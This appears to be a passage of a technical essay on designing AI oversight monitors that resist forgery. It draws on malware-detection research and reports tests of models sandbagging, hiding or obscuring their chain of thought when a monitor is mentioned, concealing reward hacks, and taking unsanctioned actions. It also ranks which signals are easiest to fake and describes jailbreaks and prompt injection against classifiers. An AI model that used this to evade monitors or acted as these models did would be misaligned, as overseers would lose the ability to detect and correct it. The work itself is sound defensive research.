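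Incer, Theodorides and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Malware Detection Using Monotonic Classification*, built a malware detector on this principle. They examined 13 categories of features to find which changes an attacker could make easily without breaking the malware. They dropped features that attackers could easily change in both directions, such as the internet addresses a program contacts. They kept eight categories in which easy changes went only one way, and trained a classifier whose score those changes could never lower.

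Some features needed rewording first. Malware authors often use a packer, a tool that hides a program's contents, and can easily switch from one packer to another. Incer and colleagues therefore replaced the separate features for each packer with a single feature for using any packer. A one-way rule can also use evidence of innocence if that evidence is hard to forge. An attacker can easily remove a digital signature but would struggle to get a trusted company to sign malware, so Incer and colleagues could let the lack of a trusted signature raise the score.

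In tests on programs that appeared after the ones it had trained on, the detector caught 61.9 percent of malware with a false-positive rate of 1.0 percent, averaged over five periods. An ordinary classifier with all the features caught 74.6 percent with a false-positive rate of 0.9 percent, but an attacker could evade it with easy changes.

Running both detectors and raising the alarm if either fires recovers most of the difference. These are some of the combinations Incer and colleagues tried:

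| False-positive rate of one-way detector | Malware it catches | False-positive rate of both together | Malware at least one catches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.24% | 37% | 0.98% | 72% |
| 0.42% | 51% | 1.08% | 74% |
| 0.56% | 56% | 1.10% | 73% |
| 0.92% | 62% | 1.10% | 70% |

The second column is the share of malware that easy changes can't hide. In the third row, the pair catches nearly as much malware as the ordinary detector when nobody is evading it, and still catches 56 percent when every attacker is evading it. The ordinary detector had a false-positive rate of 0.79 percent. The pair's rate was 1.10 percent, less than the 1.35 percent sum of the two detectors' rates, because some of their false alarms overlap.

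Microsoft adopted the idea for its antivirus service in late 2018 and later ran three one-way models. They catch less malware overall than its ordinary models, so Microsoft runs both kinds together. One of the one-way models protects an average of 200,000 devices a month from malware that nothing else catches. Microsoft made these models ignore digital signatures because criminals had impersonated real businesses to obtain trusted certificates. Incer and colleagues had counted signatures only from a list of well-known signers, which is harder to get around, but the impersonations show that a signal can stop being hard to forge.

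Microsoft feeds the results of all its models into a further model that makes the final decision. Unless that model is also one-way, clean results elsewhere could still cancel a one-way model's warning. Herzog and colleagues found a similar problem in their Android detectors. Replacing the sum with a maximum wasn't enough, because a higher value could still push later calculations toward a benign verdict, and a fully informed attacker evaded those versions more than 96 percent of the time. Making only the last layer one-way left evasion at 100 percent. The attacker never evaded detectors that were one-way from start to finish, but evaded all but one of the others at least 95.7 percent of the time.

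Gimenez, Sivaprasad and Fritz (2025), in *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design*, explain why something like a one-way rule is hard to avoid. They start from a list of changes an attacker can make and call a detector robust if none of those changes can turn a "malicious" verdict into a "benign" one. A detector is robust if the changes never lower a feature and raising a feature never lowers the score. They also prove that any robust detector can be rewritten as a one-way rule on suitably processed features. A monitor therefore can't lower an agent's score for a clean signal that the agent can forge without effort and also guarantee that forging it will never cancel an alarm.

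The guarantee covers only the changes on the list, and the choice of features matters. Gimenez and colleagues warn against features based on proportions, since an attacker can shrink the proportion of anything by adding more of something else. A monitor that scored the share of an agent's steps that look suspicious would have this weakness. If 10 of 100 steps look suspicious, the share is 10 percent, but adding 900 harmless steps lowers it to 1 percent. The added steps would not change the number of suspicious steps or the score of the worst one.

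### What one-way rules give up

The main drawback is that a weak signal can no longer clear an innocent session. In the earlier example with a reasoning channel and an action channel, 9.8 percent of innocent sessions had a flag from the action channel but none from the reasoning channel. The absence of a reasoning flag offset the action flag, leaving a score of +0.02. If the reasoning channel could only raise the score, those sessions would score +1.61. With a threshold of 1, the false-positive rate would rise from 2 to 11.8 percent, while the detection rate would rise only from 80 to 90 percent. Raising the threshold to 2 would remove the extra false alarms, but then an action flag alone would never trigger an alarm.

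Herzog and colleagues measured the loss with the F1 score, which combines the share of malware a detector catches with the share of its alarms that are correct. One-way versions lost 18 to 65 percent of their F1 score. The main design lost 20 percent, from 48.1 to 38.4 out of 100, and still beat ten of the twelve existing detectors they tested.

More detailed evidence can reduce the loss. When the detector could read only 10,000 features, 32 percent of malware had no features beyond those of some harmless app, so a one-way rule couldn't flag the malware without also flagging that app. When the detector could read every feature, that share fell to 3 percent. Similarly, a monitor that records only whether an agent used the command line will do worse under a one-way rule than one that records which commands the agent ran.

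One-way scores also become a problem in long tasks. *Monotonic models for real-time dynamic malware detection* applies them to a log of a running program's behaviour, where each new line can raise the program's suspicion score but never lower it. Harmless activity therefore can't hide an earlier bad action, which would be useful for monitoring an AI agent. However, if the monitor raises an honest agent's score by mistake, the score can't come back down. If an honest agent had a 0.1 percent chance of a false alarm each hour, the chance of at least one over 100 hours would be 9.5 percent.

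Ferrando describes a similar problem with rules such as "never make an unapproved request". If an agent makes one and the system blocks it, the rule remains broken, so a strict policy will also reject the agent's later requests, even valid ones. Ferrando's solution is a gate that checks only whether the current request is allowed, given what has happened so far, while a separate record keeps the earlier violation.

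### Limiting what each channel can contribute

One compromise lets a clean signal lower suspicion by only a limited amount. In 1965 the statistician Peter Huber studied how to choose between two hypotheses when a small share of the observations might come from any source. He proved that the best test in the worst case still multiplies likelihood ratios, but first caps each one at an upper and a lower limit so that one bad observation can't outweigh all the others.

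The lower limit is the one that protects a monitor against forged innocence. In the example with a threshold of 3 and the strong detector at +5, it has these effects:

| Most the weak channels can subtract | Cheapest attack | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Original limits of 1.5, 1 and 2 | Forge A and part of B | 2.5 |
| 0.5 each | Forge A, B and C, and lower the strong detector by 0.5 | 31.5 |
| 0.5 in total | Forge A, and lower the strong detector by 1.5 | 75.5 |
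| Nothing | Lower the strong detector by 2 | 100 |

A limit of 0.5 suits a channel that about 60 percent of guilty parties can forge, according to the earlier 1/ε rule. If a single act can forge several channels, they should share one limit, as in the third row.

An upper limit makes the monitor easier to beat here. If the strong detector could add at most 4 points, the attacker would need to remove only 1 point, which forging A would do at a cost of 1. An upper limit is worthwhile when someone might plant incriminating evidence or when a detector sometimes produces extremely inaccurate readings. Otherwise, the monitor should limit exculpatory signals much more tightly than incriminating ones.

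Spreading weight evenly across features also stops any one of them from dominating. One way to do this is to train many versions of a detector, each on a random subset of the features, and average them. Versions without the most informative feature rely on others, so the average tends to have more even weights.

Evenly spread weights helped Demontis and colleagues' malware detector, which had thousands of features, but they help much less when a monitor has only a few channels that differ greatly in how hard they are to forge. The weights in the four-channel example are already equal, and the attack still takes only 2.5 units of effort.

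### Evidence an attack can't do without

A monitor can also look for things an attacker needs. *Improving Robustness of ML Classifiers against Realizable Evasion Attacks Using Conserved Features* (Tong, Li and colleagues, 2017) studied malicious PDF files, which often carry a script that runs when someone opens them. It calls a feature conserved if changing that feature alone would break the attack. Only 8 of one detector's 6,087 features were conserved, and 7 of another's 961.

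To test the detectors, they used a program that repeatedly inserts, deletes and swaps parts of a malicious file, then runs each version in a sandbox to check that it still does harm. Of 100 malicious files, the first detector withstood this attack on 16 and the second on 2. Tong and colleagues then retrained both detectors on simulated attacks:

| Training | First detector | Second detector |
|---|---|---|
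| Original | 16% | 2% |
| Simulated attacker can change any feature | 62% | 70% |
| Simulated attacker can't change conserved features | 87% | 100% |
| Trained on the real attack program | 96% | 98% |

Training on one attack gave little protection against others, even though the last row looks best overall. When Tong and colleagues tried a different attack, which adds features from harmless files, most detectors trained on the real attack program caught nothing, while those trained with conserved features caught everything.

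Using only conserved features was a mistake, however. The first detector, cut down to its 8 conserved features, missed 11 percent of ordinary malware and wrongly flagged 4 percent of harmless files. An attacker could also hide the features without removing what they stood for. To evade a third detector, Tong and colleagues wrote the names of the relevant PDF commands in a numerical code that PDF readers decode but the detector didn't. The version with only conserved features then caught nothing, while the version that used all the features and was trained with the conserved ones held fixed still caught 98 percent.

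The most predictive features are often the wrong ones to rely on. When Tong and colleagues used a standard statistical method to choose 8 features, only 3 were conserved, meaning that the attack needs them to work. Malicious PDFs often lack an author's name, for example, but only because attackers don't bother to add one. Developers of an AI monitor should therefore check whether misconduct has to leave a trace in each channel or whether past offenders were just careless. An agent that steals data has to move it somewhere, but it can leave the theft out of its reasoning.

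A conserved feature still needs a suitable fusion rule, because forged signals elsewhere can cancel it in a plain sum.

### Checks made one after another

Even when an attacker has to pass every check, the timing of the checks can affect how much effort that takes. *Sequential Strategic Screening* (Cohen, Sharifi-Malvajerdi and colleagues, 2023) compares applicants who face several tests at once with applicants who face them one at a time and can change their features in between.

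Suppose an applicant has two features, x and y, which both start at 0. The first test requires 4y − 3x to be at least 1, and the second requires x to be at least 1. We measure the effort of a change by the straight-line distance moved. If the applicant must pass both tests at once, the nearest point that works is x = 1, y = 1, at a distance of √2, or about 1.41. If the tests come one after the other, the applicant can raise y to 0.25 to pass the first, then raise x to 1 to pass the second, for a total distance of 1.25. The applicant would fail the first test after the second move, but that test isn't repeated.

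The saving can be far larger. Suppose the first test requires x/300 + y to be at least 1 and the second requires x/300 − y to be at least 1. To pass both at once, the applicant must raise x to 300. If the tests are taken one after the other, the applicant can set y to 1 for the first and then to −1 for the second, for a total cost of 3.

An agent could exploit a monitor that reviews the agent's plan before a task and its actions during the task but doesn't compare the two. The agent could write an innocent plan, pass the review and then do something else. If the monitor keeps the plan and judges it together with the actions, the agent has to satisfy both checks at once.

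Cohen and colleagues prove that applicants gain nothing from taking the tests separately if raising a feature can never turn a pass into a fail. The result assumes that the applicant initially fails every test and that the effort of changing features behaves like a distance. In the first example, changing direction is worthwhile because raising x helps on the second test but hurts on the first.

Their defence is to make every test stricter by the full amount that an applicant is able to move. This keeps out every unqualified applicant, and no other set of adjusted tests that does so accepts more qualified ones. In a monitor, though, stricter tests would cause false alarms about honest models, as raising a single cutoff would, so judging all the evidence together is better when practical.

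### Choosing a rule

| Rule | Cost to beat | False alarms | Best use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | Cheapest set of forgeries that closes the gap | Fewest for a given detection rate, if nobody forges and the scores are accurate | Channels that are all hard to forge |
| Any flag raises the alarm | Sum of the costs of silencing every flag | Up to the sum of the channels' rates | Channels that reveal different kinds of misconduct |
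| All channels must flag | Cost of silencing the cheapest flag | Very few | Channels that are all hard to forge, when a false alarm would do serious harm |
| Vote or median | Cost of breaking the majority, or nothing if the strong detector flags alone | Few | Several records of the same fact |
| Cheap check first | Cost of fooling the easier check | Few | Saving computation, with random checks of cleared sessions |
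| One-way score | Cost of lowering the incriminating readings themselves | More, because clean signals can't clear anyone | Channels where innocence is easy to fake |
| One-way detector beside an ordinary one | Cost of fooling both | Up to the sum of the two rates | Keeping ordinary accuracy with a guaranteed minimum |
| Limited contributions | Between a sum and a one-way score | Between a sum and a one-way score | Channels that some guilty parties can forge |
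| Even weights | Many small forgeries | Slightly more than with the most accurate weights | Thousands of features that are equally hard to fake |
| Separate checks in turn | At most the cost of passing them all at once | Up to the sum of the checks' rates | Cases where the evidence isn't all available at once |

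## How easily AI models can fake the signals they give off

The choice between these rules depends on how hard each channel is to forge. Researchers have begun to measure this, mostly by asking an AI model to make a channel look a certain way and counting how often it succeeds. These tests show what the model can do on request, but not what it would do unprompted or what it could learn from training that rewards clean readings.

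### Answers about itself

A model can write a false answer about itself as easily as a true one. The main risk to the model is that a record such as a command log contradicts the false answer, but no log shows what the model was trying to achieve.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a test in which Apollo Research gave Astra a simulated research task. Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. But when asked follow-up questions, Astra sometimes repeated the false claims or withheld a correction. If a monitor counted the labels and the answers as independent evidence, one decision by the model could corrupt both.

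Even a sincere answer can mislead a monitor. UK AISI's *Incident Report* describes how some agents took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations during tests of models' hacking skills in July 2026. The technical paper, which the programmer Simon Willison quotes, counts 19 instances of unsanctioned action on the live internet in 122 attempts. In the most serious one, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 tried and failed to get malicious code into a real open-source project.

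UK AISI later replayed the scenario to find out why this had happened. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026) reports that the model often said attacking would be harmful when researchers asked it separately. But telling it that the target was a real, unrelated person didn't make it attack less often.

The model's answer may have been sincere, since people also do things they condemn. Whether or not it was, the answer is weak evidence for a monitor. Suppose that 95 percent of harmless models answer that such an attack would be harmful, and so do 80 percent of models that would carry it out. The answer then has a likelihood ratio of only about 1.2 in favour of innocence, even if no model is trying to deceive.

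### The final output

Developers train models to follow instructions about their answers, so models have a lot of control over this channel, though not perfect control. Fu, Li and colleagues found in *Scaling Reasoning, Losing Control* that training models to reason often made them worse at following instructions, especially when the models wrote at length.

How hard it is for an agent to produce a clean output depends on where the harm is. An agent that has already copied confidential data somewhere can still hand over good work. But if the harm is in the work itself, such as a deliberate weakness in a program, the agent has to disguise the weakness or leave it out.

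Sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance, is especially easy to disguise because a wrong answer looks the same whether the model couldn't produce the right one or withheld it. When OpenAI told Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol to underperform on a multiple-choice test of dangerous knowledge, both lowered their accuracy from 84.8 to 68.9 percent. The first layer of OpenAI's production monitoring flagged almost none of the sandbagging, although it could read the models' reasoning and answers.

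A tester may still notice sandbagging by comparing results across many tests. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra is hard to monitor*, points out that a model's results should be consistent with each other. A model that fails an easy task after passing a harder one of the same kind looks suspicious. To avoid suspicion, a sandbagging model would have to fail in a pattern that fits a weaker model, which is harder than getting individual questions wrong.

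### Control over written reasoning

In early 2026, most models had much less control over their chains of thought than over their answers, though they write both. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* introduces CoT-Control, a set of more than 13,000 tasks for measuring this control. Each task combines a problem from an existing benchmark, such as a science question or a software repair, with one instruction about the reasoning. For example, the model may have to reason only in lowercase letters, avoid certain words relevant to the problem, or add a given word to every sentence. The score is the share of reasoning texts that follow the instruction.

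The researchers tested 13 reasoning models. The lowest score was 0.1 percent, and no frontier model scored above 15.4 percent. The models were much better at obeying such instructions in their answers than in their reasoning. They often noted in their reasoning that they were breaking the rule and then kept breaking it, so they had understood the task.

Several things affected the scores:

- Larger models had somewhat more control, though the effect tapered off at larger sizes.
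- Models had less control when they reasoned for longer.
- Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts, reduced control. One small open model's score fell by more than a factor of ten over the course of training.
- Telling models that someone was monitoring or evaluating them raised their scores slightly.
- An automated search for better prompts raised scores on the instructions it had practised on, but the gains transferred poorly to new kinds of instruction.

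OpenAI considered this low control good news for monitoring, but warned that it doesn't guarantee informative reasoning. The tasks measure how well models follow instructions, which is only a proxy for how well they can hide a plan. A model that can't write 1,000 words without a capital letter may still be able to leave out one incriminating sentence. Models also sometimes omit things that influenced their answers, even when they have no apparent reason to hide them.

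A low score can also have a trivial cause. *The First Few Tokens Matter* (Van Deventer, Troitskii and Ruis, 2026) found that two open models began their reasoning with "Okay" more than 98 percent of the time, even when this broke the instruction. Instructions made compliant openings more likely, but the total probability of those openings stayed below 0.25 percent. Blocking the usual opening words raised one model's average score on eight tasks from 7.8 to 25.4 percent and the other's from 2.9 to 22.5 percent. Adding an example of compliant reasoning to the prompt brought the scores to 49.0 and 37.4 percent.

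A model can't block its own opening words in this way. But the result suggests that part of the reassuring score came from a habit, and a model wouldn't need to break that habit to hide a plan halfway through its reasoning.

Van Deventer and colleagues also separate the ability to leave things out from the ability to add things or change the style. Across twelve models, those good at one were often worse at the other. In a test of whether a monitor could tell which physics theorems a model had used, models better at adding and restyling tended to be easier to monitor, while those better at leaving things out tended to be harder to monitor. This evidence is weak because there were only twelve models, and most were close to the maximum score on that test. But a model concealing misbehavior mainly needs to leave things out, so a single control score that averages these abilities could be misleading.

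### Newer models have much more control

OpenAI repeated the CoT-Control test with Astra, using only the question-answering tasks. Because longer reasoning is harder to control, it compared texts of similar length, between 750 and 1,250 tokens. The last column shows what the earlier 1/ε limit on a clean signal would be if a guilty model could forge its reasoning exactly as often as it could obey these instructions:

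| Model | Reasoning that obeyed the instruction | Limit on the likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 1.7% | 59 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 16.1% | 6.2 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 60.9% | 1.6 |

The last column is only an illustration, because obeying a formatting rule and hiding a plan are different skills. But it shows how quickly a discount for clean reasoning can become outdated. In UK AISI's own test, Astra obeyed the instruction 93 percent of the time and GPT-5.6 Sol 48 percent, although control still fell considerably as the reasoning got longer.

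Other companies' models may have had this ability earlier. In *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, Cheng (2026) says Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro has more control than any other current model, but nobody knew this at its release because CoT-Control didn't exist yet. Mowshowitz says Anthropic's Claude models also had far more control than OpenAI's until Astra caught up.

Astra's control over its reasoning increased during reinforcement learning, the opposite of what OpenAI had found in the small open model. OpenAI is still investigating why, but it is fairly confident that it put no significant direct pressure on the reasoning, and it doesn't attribute the increase to changes in the model's architecture. It found that control rose together with the ability to solve problems without writing anything down. Mowshowitz doubts that greater ability explains the whole increase, and suggests that training data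 may now contain many examples of AI companies monitoring their models' reasoning. If greater ability is the cause, each stronger model will probably be able to forge its reasoning more easily, but developers may be able to reverse the increase if it comes from something in the training.

Astra sometimes used this control without being asked. In one test, OpenAI told it to attack a decoy system, and a monitor that read only the reasoning caught every successful attack. When OpenAI mentioned the monitor to Astra, Astra wrote much less and the monitor missed some attacks. In the multiple-choice sandbagging test, mentioning the monitor made no clear difference, but when OpenAI told Astra to avoid detection, the monitor missed most of the sandbagging. The monitor still caught nearly all of GPT-5.6 Sol's sandbagging.

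Astra's reasoning can also be uninformative when nobody mentions a monitor. OpenAI found that it was often short or nearly empty. When the monitor had longer texts to read, it did about as well with Astra as with GPT-5.6 Sol in most tests. In one coding test, however, Astra tended to describe a forbidden workaround as ordinary code cleanup, while GPT-5.6 Sol was more open about getting around a rule. OpenAI doesn't consider this clear evidence of deliberate concealment.

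### When hiding the reasoning costs the model something

A model that needs to reason in writing is less able to keep signs of its plans out of that reasoning. METR (2025), an organisation that evaluates AI models, found that models told to scheme revealed their plans in their reasoning nearly 100 percent of the time. It warned that this might not hold for subtler aims or for models trained against a monitor.

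OpenAI tested this limit by asking models to solve a hard maths problem secretly while doing a programming task. It chose problems that Astra needed between 1,000 and 32,000 tokens to solve. GPT-5.6 Sol had almost no success on some problems that it could usually solve as its main task. Astra solved them, but a monitor that read both its reasoning and its actions always detected this. OpenAI concludes that Astra probably can't hide complex reasoning inside innocent-looking text.

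This protection weakens as models learn to do more reasoning without writing it down. UK AISI measured maths competition problems by how long they take a person, and estimated the length at which a model that writes no reasoning fails half the time. The estimate was 3.6 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol and 30.9 minutes for Astra. Astra may have seen some of the problems in training, which would make its figure too high.

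Mowshowitz argues that OpenAI's conclusion is also too optimistic about tasks that do need written reasoning. A revolutionary who knows that the secret police read his notebook can still use it to write down train times. Similarly, a model could openly work through the innocent-looking parts of a harmful plan. The maths test couldn't reveal this because its monitor was looking for any irrelevant maths, which made even harmless calculations suspicious, and a monitor of ordinary work wouldn't have that clue.

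### What training can do to written reasoning

Training can make a model's reasoning less informative even without any deceptive intent. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a case at Google in which a penalty for reward hacking (earning a good grade without doing the task properly) accidentally applied to a model's written reasoning as well.

Penalizing a model for mentioning shortcuts in its reasoning doesn't separate models that avoid shortcuts from models that hide them. A model that takes a shortcut loses points if it writes about it, but may keep them if it doesn't. Reinforcement learning makes behavior that earns more points more common, so the model learns to take shortcuts without mentioning them. This can happen even if the model doesn't know that anyone is reading its reasoning.

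Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), in a passage that Cheng quotes, gives these results for a small training run that wasn't part of any production model:

| Measure | Change during training |
|---|---|
| Words related to hacking in the reasoning | Down 61% |
| Features of solutions that suggest hacking | Up 26% |
| Share of hacks that the reasoning didn't mention | From 11.2% to 36.4% |

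A developer who only counted suspicious words would have thought the problem had more than halved, when it had probably got worse. If hacks increased by 26 percent, as their telltale features did, then hacks the model didn't mention became about four times as common, while those it mentioned fell by only about a tenth. Most of the fall in suspicious words would then have come from the model saying less about each hack.

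The evidence that the penalty caused this is fairly good. In a comparable run where the penalty no longer applied to the reasoning, talk about hacking stayed roughly constant. But these were small runs, and the effect could be larger or smaller in a production model.

The change also affects how much weight a fusion rule should give to clean reasoning. If 98 percent of honest runs have clean reasoning, as in the earlier two-channel example, the likelihood ratio of clean reasoning in favour of innocence fell from 8.8 to 2.7 during training. A monitor that kept using the old ratio would overstate the odds that a hacking model with clean reasoning was innocent by a factor of more than three.

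A penalty can have this kind of effect even if it doesn't target bad behaviour. *Predicting when RL training breaks chain of thought* describes a model that has to keep track of coin flips. When penalised for long reasoning, it starts using abbreviations that an outsider can no longer interpret with certainty. The paper distinguishes rewards that conflict with informative reasoning, as this penalty does, from those that are unrelated to it or support it. Developers could use this distinction to predict which kinds of training will make the chain of thought less reliable for monitoring.

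Deliberate training can also increase control. Van Deventer and colleagues cite work by Nishimura-Gasparian and Parikh showing that a little fine-tuning raised models' control over their reasoning. They also cite Haskins and colleagues, who trained models on documents about monitoring and found that those with more control became more likely to obscure their reasoning. A low score when a model is asked to control its reasoning is therefore weak evidence of what it could do after a little more training.

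### Actions that the harm depends on

An agent chooses its own actions, but it can't leave out the ones its plan needs, just as a malicious PDF can't do harm without the features that Tong and colleagues call conserved.

Sometimes the agent can hide such an action by giving up only part of its aim. Suppose a monitor flags any agent that copies more than 10 files a day to an outside address. An agent that wants 1,000 files could avoid the flag by copying 10 a day. Faking the signal this way would take 100 days, and someone might discover or stop the agent in that time.

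Like Taylor, OpenAI expects action-only monitoring to work when the action is obviously incriminating. But subtle sabotage can look like an honest mistake, and deliberately poor work on safety research can look like a lack of skill. In such cases, a guilty agent may not have to change its actions at all to avoid detection.

In OpenAI's tests, the more useful signal to monitor depended on whether the model was trying to hide. Baker, Huizinga and colleagues found in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* that reading a model's reasoning could be far more effective than watching only its actions and outputs. OpenAI found the same for Astra on average, using tests from *Monitoring Monitorability*, by Guan, Wang and colleagues, that didn't tell the model to avoid the monitor. But when OpenAI told Astra to commit sabotage in secret, monitors that saw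 its actions did significantly better than those that saw only its reasoning. Actions were therefore harder to fake than written reasoning.

A monitor that sees an action can still misjudge it. In one of the sabotage tests, Astra presented a harmful change as part of a permitted test, and a monitor with access to both its reasoning and its actions didn't rate the change as suspicious enough to flag. Such failures were rare with a monitor that OpenAI designed for this setting to catch as much as possible. OpenAI's production system, which also has to decide when to page the security team, sometimes gave the sabotage too low a priority.

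### Activations

Activations are harder to fake than words because a model doesn't control them as directly. However, training can weaken activation probes, so a probe that works on one version of a model may not work on the next. OpenAI says it is investigating activation monitoring as one alternative to reading the chain of thought. Developers shouldn't assume that the lack of direct control makes this channel safe until someone measures how far current models can change their activations on request.

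### Ranking the channels

The same channel can be hard to fake in one task and easy in another, so this ranking separates the cases. It runs from the hardest to fake to the easiest:

| Rank | Signal | What faking it costs the model | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Actions that the harm depends on | Some or all of its aim | Fairly firm: follows from what the harm requires, and supported by OpenAI's sabotage tests |
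| 2 | Reasoning, when the harmful part of the task can't be done without it | Failure at that part, or a high risk of exposure | Moderate: a few tests of recent models |
| 3 | Activations | Unknown | Weak: the model lacks direct control, but training can weaken probes |
| 4 | Reasoning, when the model can do the harmful part without it | Little for Astra, more for some earlier models | Firm that control has risen, moderate that models can use it to hide |
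| 5 | Actions that could be honest mistakes | Little, beyond keeping a consistent pattern | Moderate: mainly tests of sandbagging |
| 6 | Final output, when the harm is elsewhere | Almost nothing | Firm that models control their outputs |
| 7 | Answers about its own aims and conduct | Almost nothing, unless a record contradicts them | Moderate: few direct tests, but such answers can be uninformative even when sincere |

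The ranking is more reliable at the top and bottom than in the middle. Activations could belong almost anywhere between second and fifth place, and experiments that reward a model for clean activation readings could help settle this. Reasoning may also move down the ranking. OpenAI found that Astra could reveal less of its cheating when told to be harder to monitor, so a model could make its reasoning seem more or less trustworthy in the tests that developers use to rank reasoning as a signal.

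## Weighting the signals in an AI monitor

Activation probes are hard to rank because few people have measured how easily a model or a user can fake their readings. Even so, Anthropic has built a monitor that gives a probe more than half the weight.

### Anthropic's probe and classifier

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, describe a system that guards Claude Sonnet 4.5 against jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick a model into giving help it should refuse. It looks for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. An activation probe scores every exchange while Claude writes its reply. If the score passes a threshold, a separate classifier also reads the exchange, and the final score is

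0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

where both scores are log odds. During a month-long trial on real traffic, the probe passed about 5.5 percent of exchanges to the classifier, and the system flagged 0.05 percent. It used about 40 times less computing power than an earlier design in which one classifier read everything.

Anthropic also offered rewards to people who could break the system. Participants spent about 1,736 hours on 198,000 attempts and found one serious vulnerability, an attack that got detailed answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions, but nobody got all eight. This is good evidence about attackers with that much time, but it may not apply to better equipped ones. Participants in the reward programme also failed to get all eight answers from the previous version, while experts outside the programme succeeded using automated tools and a lot of effort.

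Cunningham and colleagues don't explain the exact 55/45 split, but in their experiments they chose the weights that let through the fewest attacks from a fixed set of about 7,000 recorded exchanges. Equal weights did almost as well. The data contain some forgery because the people in those exchanges were trying to evade detection, but they couldn't adapt to the weights being tested.

Lowering the probe's score by one point lowers the total by 0.55, compared with 0.45 for the classifier. By the ratio rule for attacks on a sum, the probe is therefore the better target unless lowering its score by a point takes at least 22 percent more effort than lowering the classifier's. The classifier also runs only if the probe's score is high enough, so an attacker who can keep that score low avoids the classifier.

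The design therefore depends on the probe being hard to fool. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* says it is, because internal representations are much harder to manipulate than outputs. But the reward programme tested the two parts of the system only together. An earlier Anthropic study, *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, warned that probes might do worse than separate classifiers under direct attack, partly because probes are built into the model the attacker is manipulating.

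### Equal accuracy, unequal resistance

Google's monitor for Gemini also pairs a probe with a language model, but instead of adding their scores, it uses the language model only for the 8 percent or so of cases that the probe leaves unclear. Kramár and colleagues report how often each one misses requests for help with cyber attacks when it works alone:

| Requests | Probe misses | Gemini 2.5 Flash misses |
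|---|---|---|
| Plain | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Altered with known jailbreaks | 2.4% | 8.7% |
| Rewritten as stories by Gemini 2.5 Pro | 42% | 21% |

The two detectors miss the same share of plain requests. The probe misses fewer known jailbreaks than the other detector, but twice as many requests hidden in stories. A developer who compared them only on plain requests would have no reason to prefer either, and one who tested only known jailbreaks would choose the probe, even if attackers were likely to hide their requests in stories.

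The ranking of filters against prompt injection (planting instructions in the data an agent reads) can also reverse when attacks adapt. In *AutoDojo* (2026), fixed attacks never got past the PIGuard filter and got past the ProtectAI filter 7.2 percent of the time. Attacks that adapted to the filters succeeded 28.0 percent of the time against PIGuard and 15.4 percent against ProtectAI. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) reports that defences with almost perfect results on public tests are often among the easiest to break with new attacks.

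Research on combining AI monitors has mostly not addressed this problem. *Combining Cost Constrained Runtime Monitors for AI Safety* (Hua, Baskerville and colleagues, 2025) uses likelihood ratios to get the most detection from a fixed budget, but takes each monitor's performance as given. *Ensemble Monitoring for AI Control* (2026) found that the best mix of three different monitors improved detection 2.4 times as much as three identical ones. *Decorrelation Is Not Complementarity* (Jha, 2026) found that the skill of the individual monitors mattered more than how rarely they agreed, but a monitor that is skilled and different from the others can still be easy to fool.

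### A procedure for setting the weights

The following procedure is an inference from the theory in earlier sections. Experiments support some of its steps, but not yet the whole procedure.

1. Estimate how often a guilty party can forge each channel, using attacks with a stated budget.
2. Recalculate each channel's likelihood ratio to allow for that much forging.
3. Group the channels that a single act can forge, and treat each group as one channel.
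4. Limit how far an easily forged group can lower suspicion, or don't let it lower suspicion at all.
5. Reset the alarm threshold to keep false alarms within an acceptable rate.
6. Repeat the procedure when the model changes.

For the first step, the attacker has to carry out the forbidden task while making one channel look innocent. The estimate is the share of attempts that achieve both, so failing at the task counts toward the difficulty of forging the channel. For example, Cunningham and colleagues tested two jailbreaks that disguise both the request and the reply. The disguises cut Claude Opus 4's score on a set of hard science questions from 74 percent to 49 percent with one jailbreak and 32 percent with the other.

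The result of an attack on a monitor means little unless it is reported with the number of attempts, any feedback the attacker got from the monitor and any extra training. In *Correlated Failures of AI Approval Monitors*, Zanolini (2026) used a language model to write notes that might persuade Claude Opus 5.5 to approve fraudulent payments. None of the 320 attempts worked, which is still compatible with a true success rate of up to about 1.2 percent. Zanolini also says that the result applies only to the attacks tried, and the search for those cost about $76. A developer who worries about scheming models should assume that every scheming model will try to forge a signal, and use the attack's success rate as the probability that the signal is forged.

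Zanolini's main experiment supports the grouping step. Four small language models each checked payments against three records, making twelve monitors: an invoice email, the company's own record of the supplier, and the supplier's website. Every attack that reliably got a fraud approved worked through one record and fooled only the monitors that read it. Four approvals based on the same forged invoice therefore gave about as much evidence as one.

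One rule approved a payment only if the monitors in favour had read at least two different records. On new data, it blocked 0.9 percent of correct payments, while the best rule based on counting or weighting votes blocked 7.4 percent. Both approved about 0.1 percent of frauds. However, one planted note led ten of the twelve monitors to reject correct payments, and the remaining two both read the invoice, so the rule blocked those payments. Adding a simple program that compared the payment with the company's record solved this, because the note could not affect the comparison. This approach suits payments because they have independent records, which don't exist for an agent's aims.

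In Anthropic's system, the probe and the classifier both respond to the same conversation, so one prompt might fool both. Cunningham and colleagues found that the probe and classifier agreed less on recorded jailbreaks than a pair of classifiers did. This is encouraging, but only a test with prompts designed to fool both the probe and the classifier could show whether they belong in one group.

### A worked example

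Suppose a developer monitors agents through four channels, each of which either flags a session or doesn't. The fourth checks only for actions the harm requires, such as sending data to an outside address. All the numbers here are invented.

| Channel | Flags guilty sessions | Flags innocent sessions | Score if it flags | Score if quiet | Forging probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | 80% | 2% | +3.69 | −1.59 | 60%, together with answers |
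| Answers about itself | 50% | 5% | +2.30 | −0.64 | 60%, together with reasoning |
| Activation probe | 60% | 4% | +2.71 | −0.88 | 20% |
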